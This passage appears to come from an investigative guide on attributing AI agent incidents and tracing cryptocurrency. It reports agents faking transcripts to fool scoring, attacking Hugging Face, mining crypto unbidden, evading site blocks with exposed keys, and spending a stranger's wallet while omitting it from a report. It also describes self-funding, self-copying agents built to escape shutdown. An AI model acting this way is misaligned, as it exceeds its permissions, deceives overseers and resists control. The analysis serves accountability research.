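In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the models had been going after test solutions. Analysis by the outside investigators, Wijk and colleagues, suggests that about 60% of those 100 agents were mainly trying to understand the scoring, and about 30% were mainly trying to get solutions or other agents' transcripts. Neither account involves an order, but the difference shows why an organisation's first explanation needs checking even if it is sincere.

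The transcripts were not entirely reliable. Agents had developed a way to make it look as though they had run a different command from the one they ran, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained such fakes. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the scoring program, not people, but the investigators couldn't rule out subtler fakes. The victim's log is a useful check because the agents' operator doesn't control it. For instance, Hugging Face reported cutting off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that point.

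OpenAI didn't order the conduct, but it did have warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken over an internal system. It shut that system down, made changes and resumed the tests two days later. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped the significance of the agents' communication. These events help show whether OpenAI was careless, but they aren't evidence that anybody wanted Hugging Face attacked.

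### ROME and the firewall alerts

An organisation can also mistake its own agent for an intruder. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report by Alibaba researchers on an agent model called ROME, describes such a case. During training, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported suspicious traffic from the training servers, including some that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The researchers first suspected a configuration error or a break-in.

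The alerts recurred across several training runs, so the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their system and training logs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME used tools and ran code, and the logs contained the steps that had produced the traffic. The task prompts contained no request for mining, and the tasks did not require it.

The researchers needed all of these records to reach that conclusion. The firewall could show what left the servers but not why, and a bill would only have shown that Alibaba was paying for the chips. The training logs tied the traffic to the model, and the prompts showed that the task had not called for it. An employee who wanted free cryptocurrency could still have planted an instruction elsewhere, such as in a file that the model would read. Investigators could check this by finding out who controlled the wallet that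 the mining software was set to pay. If an employee had its secret key, Alibaba's explanation would be much harder to believe.

### The Tencent Cloud fleet

Outsiders who investigate an agent usually work without these internal records. The Swarmchasers, a group of AI safety researchers, did so in October 2026. *We found a Chinese fleet* (Eicher, Elasky and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents on Tencent's cloud platform made more than 2,600 attempts to extract data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, between 28 September and 8 October. Most of the questions were mundane, such as which zoo entrance people navigate to most often. When Amap blocked the agents, they tried other routes, including access keys left exposed in public code. Most attempts failed. The researchers call the agents a fleet rather than a swarm because they found no evidence of coordination.

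The agents stored results in inboxes on a public web service. FintecDaily's *腾讯云被曝出现智能体越界事件，偷偷爬了高德11天* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that all 17 inboxes the researchers could view by 5 October were created from Tencent Cloud servers. This identifies the company that owned the servers, but anyone can rent one.

A better clue came from the agents' direct requests, which passed through a proxy, a kind of relay, that added the name "hysandbox-ats" to each one. In August, Tencent had obtained a security certificate covering web addresses that end in hysandbox.tencent-cloud.com, and "HY" is a prefix it uses for its Hunyuan AI models. An ordinary customer would have little reason to choose that name for a proxy. But whoever runs a proxy can choose its name, and certificates are usually listed in public logs, so an impostor could have copied "hysandbox" from there. Tencent might also have let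 customers or business partners use the sandbox.

The researchers became slightly more cautious as they learned more. Their preliminary report of 4 October, *We found a Chinese agent fleet* (Perez, Elasky and colleagues, 2026), called the fleet "likely from Tencent Hy". Ten days later, the full report described the sandbox as "consistent with" Hunyuan's infrastructure. FintecDaily said the evidence did not prove that Tencent was operating the agents.

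Other clues were weaker. The agents' calendars suggested an East Asian time zone, which fits many possible operators. Some agents called themselves Claude, but the researchers thought this was almost certainly wrong. FintecDaily reports that the agents' code looked more like that of Hunyuan or of GLM, a model from another Chinese company. Even knowing which model was used wouldn't identify the operator, since companies routinely use and test one another's models.

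### What the agents said about their operator

The researchers also asked the agents. After one agent left a message suggesting that agents had read the preliminary report, the researchers added text to the web page that was invisible to people but readable by an agent fetching the page. The text offered a service that would look up data on request. Like a canary, it was meant for an agent to read, but it invited a reply instead of helping a provider search its logs.

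On 7 October one agent said its operator was checking a public fact about a tourist site on Amap only to answer a factual question. It later said it was running in a restricted cloud sandbox, which it called "Tencent hysandbox". FintecDaily reports that other agents disagreed about whether they were taking a test or answering a user's question.

These statements are weak evidence about the operator. An agent normally knows only what its model learned in training, what its instructions contain and what it can find out about its surroundings. An operator can put a false company name or a harmless purpose in the instructions, as the hackers did when they told Claude that they worked for security firms. A model can also fill a gap with a plausible guess, and agents that wrongly call themselves Claude could be just as wrong about whom they work for. This agent was also asking strangers for help,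 which gave it a reason to describe its task as innocent.

Even the sandbox's name may not be independent confirmation. The agent had apparently found the researchers through a page that already discussed Tencent and "hysandbox-ats", so it could have been repeating what it read there. An answer would be better evidence if it contained something the researchers had not published but could check elsewhere, such as when the operator started the task.

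### Tencent's answer

On 16 October Tencent acknowledged that the agents were its own. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026), a Reuters report, says the company was using them to evaluate third-party models. Tencent's Hunyuan unit said the activity did not come from Hunyuan models and that a review had found no evidence of deliberate targeting or coordination. The company also said it was tightening its network controls and monitoring of agents.

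Tencent's acknowledgement is strong evidence that it ran the fleet, because a company has little reason to accept blame for somebody else's agents. Its denial of deliberate targeting is much weaker evidence, because Tencent would probably have denied it either way.

According to the summary above Udinmwen (2026), *Invisible website text made a rogue AI fleet on Tencent Cloud*, Tencent blamed "third-party AI testing", which could mean that another company was doing the testing. In the Reuters account, Tencent did the testing and only the models came from elsewhere, which would make Tencent the operator.

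The recorded activity fits a test better than commercial scraping, although Tencent has its own map service and somebody there could in theory have wanted a rival's data. FintecDaily reports that the researchers had recorded queries about at least 216 places by early October. The full total was probably higher, because some logs had expired and the fleet ran until 8 October, but a national map service would need data on far more places. The agent that asked for help also said its task was complete once it had confirmed a single number.

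A test could still have included an order to get the data. The questions were about the habits of Amap's users, so whoever wrote them probably expected the agents to look at Amap. It is less clear whether anyone approved of getting round its defences or using other companies' keys. The task prompts would help answer this, especially if they included instructions for what to do when a website blocked the agents.

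### Telling an unordered act from an ordered one

The software company in the freight case would have four main kinds of record that could show whether its engineers were telling the truth.

| Record | Expected if somebody ordered the break-in | Expected if nobody did | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompts | A freight company as the target, or permission to attack outsiders | A task that doesn't require attacking an outsider | The order may have come later or through another agent |
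| Reasoning logs | References to the order | Comments that the target is out of bounds | An agent can misstate its reasons or leave them out |
| Staff messages | Talk of the target beforehand, questions about progress | No mention of it until an alert, then attempts to stop the agent | Staff may have used private phones |
| Use of the proceeds | An employee opens the files or controls the ransom wallet | Nobody touches the files or the money | The person who gave the order may be waiting |

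Messages written before anyone outside knew about the break-in are the most useful. An engineer who writes "what on earth is it doing?" on Saturday night has less reason to feign surprise than one who writes it on Monday, after the police have called. The most incriminating evidence would be that somebody saw the attack in progress and told the agent to continue. That would make the operation a directed one from then on, even if it had started by accident.

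Some instructions make misconduct more likely without ordering it. An engineer who tells an agent to get the top score "whatever it takes" hasn't ordered a break-in, but has removed a reason for the agent to stop short of one. Training can have a similar effect. OpenAI had trained the main model in the Hugging Face attack to be highly persistent, which may help explain why agents kept going when their tasks were impossible. That is a reason to examine how the company trained the model, though training a model to persist is not the same as instructing it to attack anybody.

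### Checking the organisation's account

An organisation under suspicion controls most of the evidence that could clear it. It may choose which transcripts to hand over, and it could easily leave out a single damaging message. Outside investigators therefore need a way to test whether the records are complete.

Wijk and colleagues checked how complete their transcripts were by picking random messages from the agents' board and looking for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. OpenAI had initially given them about 285 selected transcripts, and they could trace only three of 15 sampled messages related to the attack to an agent in that set. OpenAI later repeated the test on a larger sample and put the coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple keyword search, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators found the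 exact action behind 93 of 100 messages, and they estimated that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

If a single instruction to attack Hugging Face had been hidden at random in that activity, the smaller set would have missed it about 70% of the time and the larger one less than 10%. But a company that wanted to conceal an order wouldn't remove records at random. Investigators need to choose the search terms themselves and run them on the original logs, preferably copies that neither the agents nor the team under investigation could have changed.

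They also need records of what people did. The METR investigation relied mainly on transcripts and the message board, along with conversations in some depth with nine researchers. Ruling out an order more firmly would also have required staff messages, records of who launched each run and with what settings, and the log of who opened the stolen files. Those records would have to cover the weeks before the attack as well. OpenAI limited the review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response to the incident.

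With access to the model, investigators could also give it the same tasks in a sealed copy of the test environment, with no instruction to attack anyone. If it repeatedly tried to break into outside systems, they could explain the original attack without assuming an order. If it never did, they would have reason to look harder for a missing instruction, although the copy might lack something that set off the original attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had locked it away after the incident.

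The analysis also has to be independent. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. The researchers noticed no lies but weren't confident they would have caught one. Using another company's model would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's system process its transcripts or run an open-weight model on its own machines.

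Companies have good reasons to limit access, since transcripts can reveal security weaknesses and how a model was trained. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report, although METR says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admits that worries about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally through independent researchers.

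Voluntary investigation works best with companies that have little to hide. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, suggested that the law should require companies to submit to outside investigation once an incident is serious enough. The commenter's model was the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States. Such a body could demand staff messages and publish its findings without the company's approval.

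Police can already compel a company to produce internal records, but they need a reason to keep the case open. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. He said this on the day OpenAI published its first account, five weeks before the METR report, so he was judging a partner's explanation, not reporting an independent finding.

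## Cryptocurrency flows

Suppose the freight company pays the ransom in Bitcoin. Anyone can watch the money move between addresses on the public blockchain, but to link an address to a name, investigators have to follow the money to a company that has the name on record. This is usually an exchange, which swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and checks its customers' identities.

### Following the ransom

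Paying with bitcoin is a little like paying with a banknote. Somebody who received 1 bitcoin and wants to pay 0.25 has to spend the whole coin, and the other 0.75 comes back as change, usually to a new address. These figures come from an example in *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019). A payment can also combine money from several addresses. The invented transactions below ignore fees.

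| When | Money comes from | Money goes to |
|---|---|---|
| March | A customer's withdrawal from Exchange A | 0.37 to address S |
| Monday | The freight company | 4.00 to address R, the one in the ransom note |
| Tuesday | 4.00 from R and 0.37 from S | 4.20 to T and 0.17 to U |
| Wednesday | 0.17 from U | 0.01 to a second hosting company and 0.16 to W |
| Thursday | 4.20 from T | 4.20 to D, an address at Exchange B |

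Investigators start from the payment address in the ransom note and assume the attackers control it. This is usually safe because the attackers want to be paid, but an AI agent that writes its own ransom notes could invent an address or copy one from an example.

Next they group addresses that fund the same transaction. Tuesday's payment drew on both R and S, which required the secret key to each, so one person or program probably held both. This "co-spend" rule connects the ransom to a withdrawal made in March, before the attack. The rule fails when several people combine their money in one transaction, which some privacy software arranges. It can also mislead when an exchange holds the keys, because the exchange may pay one customer with money that others deposited.

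To follow the change, investigators have to decide which of Tuesday's two outputs was the payment and which went back to the payer. T had received money before and U was new, so U looks like the change address. If so, whoever held the ransom also paid the second hosting company on Wednesday. But some wallets reuse an old address for change, and many recipients supply a new address. If the investigators mistake the payment for the change, they will blame the attackers for renting a server that was rented by someone the attackers paid.

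On Thursday the money reaches D. Exchanges commonly give each customer a deposit address and then move the deposits into a few large wallets, which tracing companies can recognise. Exchange B can look up which customer D belongs to and provide an identity document, sign-in addresses and details of a linked bank account. The trail on the blockchain ends there because the exchange pools its customers' money, so a later withdrawal could belong to any of them, and only the exchange's internal records show what this customer did next.

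The name may still be wrong. The customer might be the student, or a broker who trades for other people through one account. T might also belong to someone who bought the 4.20 bitcoins from the programmer for cash. On the blockchain, that sale would look the same as the programmer moving money between two wallets.

A longer trail is more likely to contain an error. If each of four steps had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole trail would be right about 81% of the time. With ten steps, it would be right about 60% of the time.

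### How reliable the rules are

Grouping can wrongly include an address that belongs to someone else or miss one that belongs in the group. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Address Clustering* (2016) cites a test by Nick, who used a flaw in some wallet software to learn which addresses really belonged together. The co-spend rule found more than 69% of them. Although co-spend is the most widely used rule, Müller (2026) points out that researchers have rarely checked it against reliable records of who owned which address.

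Rules for identifying change find more addresses but carry more risk of error. When *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) added an improved change rule to its grouping, the money it could trace from 15 illegal markets to exchanges rose by 13.8%, from about 824,000 to 937,000 bitcoins, even though the underlying payments were the same. *Increasing the Efficiency of Cryptoasset Investigations by Connecting the Cases* (2023), which traced money from fraud and sextortion victims, used only co-spend because other rules tend to produce false links.

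### United States v. Sterlingov

The best-known court dispute over these methods concerned Bitcoin Fog, a service that mixed customers' bitcoins to hide where they came from. US prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov, a citizen of Russia and Sweden, of running it. Sterlingov said he had only been a customer. A jury convicted him in March 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 150 months in prison, according to *Operator of 'Bitcoin Fog' Sentenced to More Than 12 Years in Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia).

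The government's experts relied partly on Reactor, a program made by the tracing company Chainalysis. They used it to assign more than 900,000 addresses to Bitcoin Fog. Money Laundering News' *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) describes its three methods: the co-spend rule, patterns of behaviour peculiar to one service, and outside information such as leaks, court documents and exchange records.

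The defence called Reactor "junk science". Its expert Jonelle Still, of the rival company CipherTrace, argued that Chainalysis' attributions were "unverifiable" and noted that no standards body oversees such companies, according to Fortune (2024). Much of the dispute was about the second method. Bitcoin Magazine reports that CipherTrace calculated a discrepancy of roughly 64% for that method in the Bitcoin Fog case, and that Still thought it grouped far too many addresses. A discrepancy that large is a good reason to check the results, but either company could be wrong.

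The court refused to let the defence see Reactor's source code. TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows* says this severely limited the defence's ability to contest the software. The court pressed for a more detailed explanation of the behavioural rules, however, and The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the defence received one.

Judge Randolph Moss let the jury hear the Chainalysis evidence. In the *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2024), he accepted that some of the methods had not been peer-reviewed and that Chainalysis kept no central record of its errors. But he found substantial evidence that the software was highly reliable and, if anything, too cautious about grouping addresses. He also noted that anyone with enough time could check a group by hand against the public blockchain.

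The court had several reasons for trusting Reactor:

- An FBI analyst, Luke Scholl, testified that exchanges' replies to subpoenas consistently matched its attributions.
- A confidential cooperating defendant reviewed a set of grouped addresses, which gave an accuracy rate of 99.9146%.
- Investigators made undercover transactions with Bitcoin Fog, and Reactor attributed the addresses correctly.
- Sterlingov's own pretrial testimony agreed that Reactor had correctly linked Bitcoin Fog to his accounts.

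The undercover transactions are probably the best of these checks, because investigators knew the right answer and the test involved the same mixer. Replies from exchanges mostly test how well Reactor identifies exchanges, which have no reason to hide their addresses. The 99.9146% figure depends on one person's honesty and memory, despite its apparent precision. A review of addresses already in a group also can't show how many the software missed.

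Sterlingov's agreement about the links is good evidence that the tracing was right. It is weak evidence that he ran the mixer, because a customer would also have sent money to Bitcoin Fog and received money from it. Prosecutors needed other evidence to show that he was the operator, including forum posts, materials found in his possession and an analysis of network addresses.

The ruling didn't establish an error rate. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* notes that the committee that revised the federal rule on expert evidence in 2023 said judges should receive an estimate of a method's error rate where possible. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that a federal appeals court upheld the conviction in September 2026 and found the forensic evidence linking Sterlingov to the mixer sufficiently reliable. The court may not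 have been endorsing Reactor, however. According to index.vn's *Bitcoin Fog appeal tests DOJ theory*, the forensic method questioned at the May hearing was the FBI's comparison of network addresses.

### A test against seized records

Better figures came after the trial. In 2025 Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, in *Ghost Clusters*, compared Chainalysis' attributions with data from three illegal services that police had seized. BestMixer was a mixer, while Hansa Market and Wall Street Market were marketplaces. Thomson Reuters gives the results:

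| Service | False-positive rate | Share of sampled addresses found |
|---|---|---|
| BestMixer | 0.01% | 25% |
| Hansa Market | 0.15% | 79% |
| Wall Street Market | 0.11% | 95% |

These results support the court's view that the software is cautious. When Chainalysis labels an address as part of one of these services, the label is very likely to be right. A missing label is much weaker evidence that an address is unrelated to the service, especially for a mixer. An address that belonged to BestMixer would have lacked a label 75% of the time, so a missing label is only about 1.3 times as likely for an unrelated address as for a BestMixer address. For Wall Street Market, the same ratio is about 20.

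An opinion piece carried by MEXC objects that Chainalysis may have developed its methods with data from these same services, and that a new service would be a harder test. This objection seems fair. A method with a low error rate per address can also still make a serious mistake in a single case. Ten wrong addresses among 10,000 barely change an estimate of a market's sales, but if one of them is the only link between a suspect and a ransom, the case against that person fails.

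### Mixers, privacy coins and bridges

A mixer takes deposits from many customers and pays each of them from the common pool, usually after a delay and in different amounts. Investigators look for payouts that match a deposit in size and timing. If the programmer puts in 4.20 bitcoins and only one set of payouts over the next two days adds up to slightly less than that, the match is fairly convincing. If a thousand customers each deposit exactly 0.1 bitcoins, investigators can't use the amounts to match payouts to deposits.

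Researchers also try to recognise a mixer's addresses from the structure of its transactions. *Topological Analysis of Mixer Activities in the Bitcoin Network* (2025) does this for the mixer Blender.io, using a Bitcoin blockchain of about 1.12 billion transactions. It takes known addresses from public label collections, which many earlier studies treated as correct. Some of those labels come from the co-spend rule, so matching them is weaker confirmation than matching a seized database.

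Privacy coins hide transaction details on the blockchain itself. Monero, the best known, mixes the real sender with decoys and conceals the amount and the recipient's address. Investigators can sometimes still match money going into Monero with money coming out, particularly if somebody converts a large sum and converts it back within hours. The match becomes weaker the longer the money stays in Monero.

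A bridge moves value between blockchains, typically by locking a coin on one and issuing a matching token on another. Many bridges do this publicly, so an investigator with the right software can often match the two transactions. Moving between chains slows investigators and becomes a serious obstacle when someone crosses repeatedly, splits the money, or combines bridges with mixers.

The overall success rate of tracing is hard to estimate because nobody can count the payments that investigators missed, but one very large theft gives some idea. In February 2025 hackers took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit, and the FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said on 20 March that about 89% of the money was still traceable, 8% had "gone dark" and 3.5% was frozen. A month later the figures were 69%, 28% and 4%. Many companies were following this theft, and an ordinary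 ransom would probably get much less attention. "Traceable" also meant only that investigators could see which addresses held the money, which didn't necessarily tell them who controlled those addresses.

### Four questions about one wallet

Investigators often ask who owns a wallet, but that combines several questions with possibly different answers. In the freight case, the wallet that received the ransom might give these:

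| Question | Where to look | Possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who first funded it? | The first payment in, and the exchange it came from | The student, whose account the programmer borrowed |
| Who holds the key? | Seized computers, phones and paper backups | The programmer and the agent each have a copy |
| What does it buy? | Payments out, and the sellers' records | A second server |
| Who cashes out? | The exchange that receives the money | A broker acting for the rival freight firm |

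The first funding and the cash-out are usually the best evidence of a person, because these are the points where ordinary money is converted into cryptocurrency or back, and exchanges check identities at both. Someone has to buy the first coins, earn them or receive them from another person, and someone who wants to pay rent or buy a car usually has to sell some. Between those points, programs can move the money any number of times without involving a bank.

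An operation's first funding helps identify who launched it. Nobody had paid a ransom yet in March, so whoever supplied the 0.37 bitcoins may have been preparing for one. But anyone can send money to a stranger's address, and wallets change hands. In the Bitcoin Fog case, prosecutors traced the payment for the mixer's domain name back to an exchange account in Sterlingov's name. The defence argued that the coins could have changed hands on the way, in which case their first holder might not have bought the domain. This explanation is more plausible when months pass between transfers than when only minutes do.

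Cash-out tends to be better evidence of who benefited. It also helps show whether an operation still has a principal, since a person is far more likely than an agent without one to convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Suppose 60% of operations that still have a principal would cash out within six months, against 5% of those that don't. A cash-out in that time would then be 12 times as likely if there is a principal. The absence of one would be only about 2.4 times as likely if there isn't (95% against 40%), because a principal may be waiting for the police to lose interest. Neither result would help much to show whether the principal steered the agent or left it to run, because the principal would want the money either way.

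The person who cashes out may only be working for the principal. In *United States of America v. 113 Virtual Currency Accounts*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered the forfeiture of 145 accounts containing money linked to alleged North Korean hacks of exchanges. US prosecutors had charged two Chinese men, Tian Yinyin and Li Jiadong, with laundering more than $100 million from one such theft. Tracing had led to real people with bank accounts, but prosecutors treated them as launderers for the hackers. The court granted the forfeiture by default, so no one contested the tracing at trial.

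A wallet's purchases can connect it to the rest of an operation. Wednesday's payment to a hosting company gives investigators a second company to ask for sign-in records. But the payment, like a paid cloud bill, doesn't show whether a person is in charge. A restaurant booking or phone top-up from the same wallet would be much better evidence of a person.

### Why a signature proves so little

Every transfer from a self-custodial wallet carries a digital signature made with the wallet's key, which both the programmer and the agent may hold. If the programmer tells the agent to pay the hosting company every month, the signatures will look the same after the programmer dies.

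Fast or regular payments at night suggest automation, but they don't rule out a person in charge. Exchanges are run by people, yet they sign withdrawals automatically all day. An irregularly timed payment doesn't prove that a person was involved either, because an agent can react to events.

The key's location is more useful evidence. A copy on the rented server shows that the agent could have signed. A handwritten backup in a drawer in the programmer's flat shows that a person could have signed too, and could probably have taken the money away from the agent. Neither copy establishes who made a particular transfer. At a trial in New York that opened in September 2026, prosecutors accused a cybersecurity consultant of stealing about $53 million from the exchange Uranium Finance. The defence argued that the government couldn't show "whose fingers were on the keyboard", according to Law360's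 *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told*. If an agent also holds the key, it may have made the transfer with no person at the keyboard.

### Telling agents from scripts in x402 payments

Some payment systems are now designed for software buyers. The most widely used one for AI agents is x402. A program requests something from a website, such as a search result, and the website replies with a price. The program then repeats its request with a signed permission to take the money. A company known as a facilitator checks the signature, puts the payment on the blockchain and covers the network fee.

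Nothing in x402 requires the payer to be an AI agent, so its payment records don't necessarily show what agents buy. *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, September 2026), a study for the tracing company TRM Labs, tried to work out how much of the money came from agents. TRM found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on the Base, Solana and Polygon blockchains since May 2025, an average of roughly 26 cents each.

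Hodge first removed payments that probably weren't genuine purchases. These were payments from an address to itself, bulk flows from only one or two payers, and payments to sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.62 million, about half. The study then applied two tests to the remaining payers:

| Test | What a payer has to do to count as an agent | Share of the $25.62 million | Amount |
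|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Pay through a facilitator, average less than a dollar a payment, and vary the amounts | 7.5% | About $1.9 million |
| Strict | Do all of that over several months, and either appear in a public register of agents or pay more than one seller | 0.6% | About $150,000 |

The tests assume that an agent uses several services and pays different prices, while a script buys the same thing repeatedly. Hodge acknowledges that this may undercount agents, because many have only one job and use one service. It could also overcount them, because an ordinary script can call several services with different prices. TRM had no list of known agents and scripts to test the method on, so 0.6% and 7.5% reflect two definitions, and the true share could lie outside that range.

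Even so, the study is a useful correction to counts that treat every payment as an agent's. Harvey, in *Who Pays the Agent?*, attributed more than $73 million in 176 million transactions to agents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, argue that the number of settlements can't measure adoption, because anyone who benefits from a high number can produce one. The totals also depend heavily on which payments a researcher counts. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) counted every payment of the same general form on five blockchains in August 2026, and found that almost all the money passed through a single bridge and very little came from agents.

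Knowing that a payer was an agent would do little to help an investigator identify the person behind it, because the same programmer could use either a script or an agent. Hodge notes that the public registers let people declare that they own an agent's address, but that declarations are voluntary and unverified, and most participants don't make them. The payments are also too small to trigger most checks on large transfers.

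The seller's records and the source of the wallet's funds are better places to look. An x402 payment accompanies a web request, so the seller may have kept the network address the request came from and a record of what the buyer wanted. Of the x402 total, 99.6% was in USDC, a cryptocurrency whose value follows the dollar. People commonly buy USDC on exchanges that check identities, so the first payment into the wallet may lead to a person even if the payments out of it do not.

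### The wallet that belonged to somebody else

That approach fails if the agent is spending a stranger's money. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model working on a cryptocurrency trading app had to get its code running on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum blockchain. Sepolia charges fees in test tokens, which have little real-world value. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) summarises OpenAI's report on the incident. The prompt included neither a funded wallet nor permission to spend tokens. The model tried to get free tokens, failed, and paid the fees from a wallet that wasn't its own.

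Identifying the wallet's owner would therefore not have identified the principal. Anyone tracing the first funding would have been looking for the person who supplied the tokens, not the company running the model. The signature was valid, and there was no cash-out to trace. The wallet's spending was the best lead of the four, because the fees went toward running a particular app, and the app's code might have led back to whoever requested the app.

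OpenAI could explain the payment from its logs, which showed that the model had considered whether it was allowed to use the wallet and had decided that it was acceptable, partly because the tokens had no cash value. OpenAI described this as a model using "its own judgment about likely harm" in place of the account holder's permission. The company had ordered the work but had not asked the model to spend anything. The model left the spending out of its final report, and staff discovered it three months later, on 25 September, during an audit of earlier runs.

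## AI agents that pay their own way

The OpenAI model that spent a stranger's test tokens needed very little money. An agent that runs for months needs enough to pay for its model, server and tools, and somebody usually has to provide it, so bills and payments often lead to a person, though sometimes the wrong one. A self-funding agent, which earns or takes enough to cover its own costs, would weaken that link between payments and a person.

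### Earn, hold, pay, copy

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe how such an agent could work:

1. The agent earns money, for instance by doing freelance design, publishing articles or trading.
2. It keeps the money in a self-custodial wallet, since it has no identity document to show a bank.
3. It pays for model calls, servers and tools, using sellers that accept cryptocurrency.
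4. Once it has saved enough, it rents another server, sends over its code, keys and memory, and starts a copy of itself.

The agent also has to adapt as prices and platforms' rules change, by testing changes to its own code and undoing the ones that fail. It pays its own way if it meets this condition over some period, such as a week:

> expected revenue ≥ model calls + tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

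Failed attempts get their own term because the agent pays for every model call, including those that lead nowhere.

A host can shut down an agent that breaks even, however much money the agent has. Copying is meant to solve this, because the agent survives as a group of copies if it starts new ones faster than hosts shut down the old ones. But each new copy costs money. If a copy costs $60 to start, for example, and lasts ten days before its host shuts it down, it has to earn $6 a day more than its running costs just to pay for its replacement.

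Qu and colleagues describe three ways to handle the copies' money. Each copy can keep its own, all of them can share a wallet with the developer, or each can keep a private wallet and send part of its surplus to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the last two to appear first because both pay the developer. That would help investigators, since regular transfers from many agents to one wallet suggest somebody is collecting the profits.

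### Whether agents can cover their costs

Qu and colleagues see limited evidence that agents can support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Small mistakes early in a long job can build up until the result is useless, and an agent that rewrites its own strategy may damage skills that used to work. Few tests measure both earnings and costs, so an agent can do well on a test while losing money on every task. In an earlier version of the paper (March 2026), Qu and colleagues also list platforms that ban automated accounts and attackers who trick an agent into sending them its money.

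The two versions of the paper differ on how close agents are to breaking even. The March version states that agents could earn enough to cover their costs on a range of tasks. The April version instead stresses that a leading agent had completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. That result comes from a 2025 test, and models have improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to what agents can earn now.

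One builder reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. Qu and colleagues also cite a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, a week of continuous work would cost $168, leaving $32 for the server and other expenses. The two figures come from different systems, so they only roughly indicate that low-paid, honest work might barely cover an agent's costs.

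An agent might earn more by stealing. Anthropic had agents look for unknown flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, using a simulator so that nobody lost anything. GPT-5 produced attacks worth $3,694, and its model calls cost $3,476, leaving a surplus of $218. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and a newer model could probably do the same work for less, although the contracts' owners can also use newer models to fix the flaws first.

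Qu and colleagues warn that an agent trying to maximise its income may begin committing crimes even if its developer never intended it to. Its victims' records could then help investigators even if no sponsor's records existed.

### Agents that nobody can switch off

In November 2024, when self-funding agents were rudimentary at best, METR published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents escape human control, earn money, buy computing power and multiply. METR found no decisive barrier to this happening on a large scale. But it was reasoning about future agents, and many smaller barriers, such as identity checks, bans and unprofitable weeks, can together make a plan fail even if none is decisive alone.

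*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the cryptocurrency research group IC3, uses the term "unstoppable autonomous agents" for agents that nobody can shut down, whether somebody released them on purpose or they escaped. As evidence that the skills such agents would need are emerging, it cites a study in which models copied themselves on a single machine, and METR's finding that the length of tasks agents can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019.

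In the same survey, Allen and colleagues make the good point that today's agents aren't unstoppable. A wallet lets an agent pay without asking anyone, but its operator can still shut down the model or server it relies on. The agent's money can be vulnerable too, because many agents would hold stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows an ordinary currency, and the companies that issue the two largest can freeze them.

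In reply to a similar objection, Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments can make self-funding agents rare but can't rule them out, since an agent can spread across several hosts and countries. This seems right, but an investigator with one unexplained agent needs to know how common self-funding ones are. If they are rare, a hidden person remains the likelier explanation.

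### Automaton

The best-known attempt to build a self-funding agent is Automaton, an open-source project by Sigil Wen's company, Conway Research. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), an Automaton manages its own wallet, rents computers, buys domain names, edits its own code and tries to earn enough to cover its costs. Conway Research sums up the incentive as "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis of the project, calls it provocative to claim that such an agent needs no human.

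A person has to start the first Automaton. SourcePulse's *automaton by Conway-Research* explains that the first run opens a set-up wizard, which creates a wallet and obtains API keys. The new wallet is empty, so somebody normally has to fund it. An Automaton that does well can start child agents and fund their wallets itself. An investigator who found a child agent would see that its first money came from another agent, and would have to trace the payments back through the parent to reach a person. The software's record of which agent started each child could shorten the search.

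It is unclear how much Automatons have earned. An agent designed to stop when it runs out of money could keep running on its owner's top-ups, so the fact that it is still running isn't evidence that it has made a profit.

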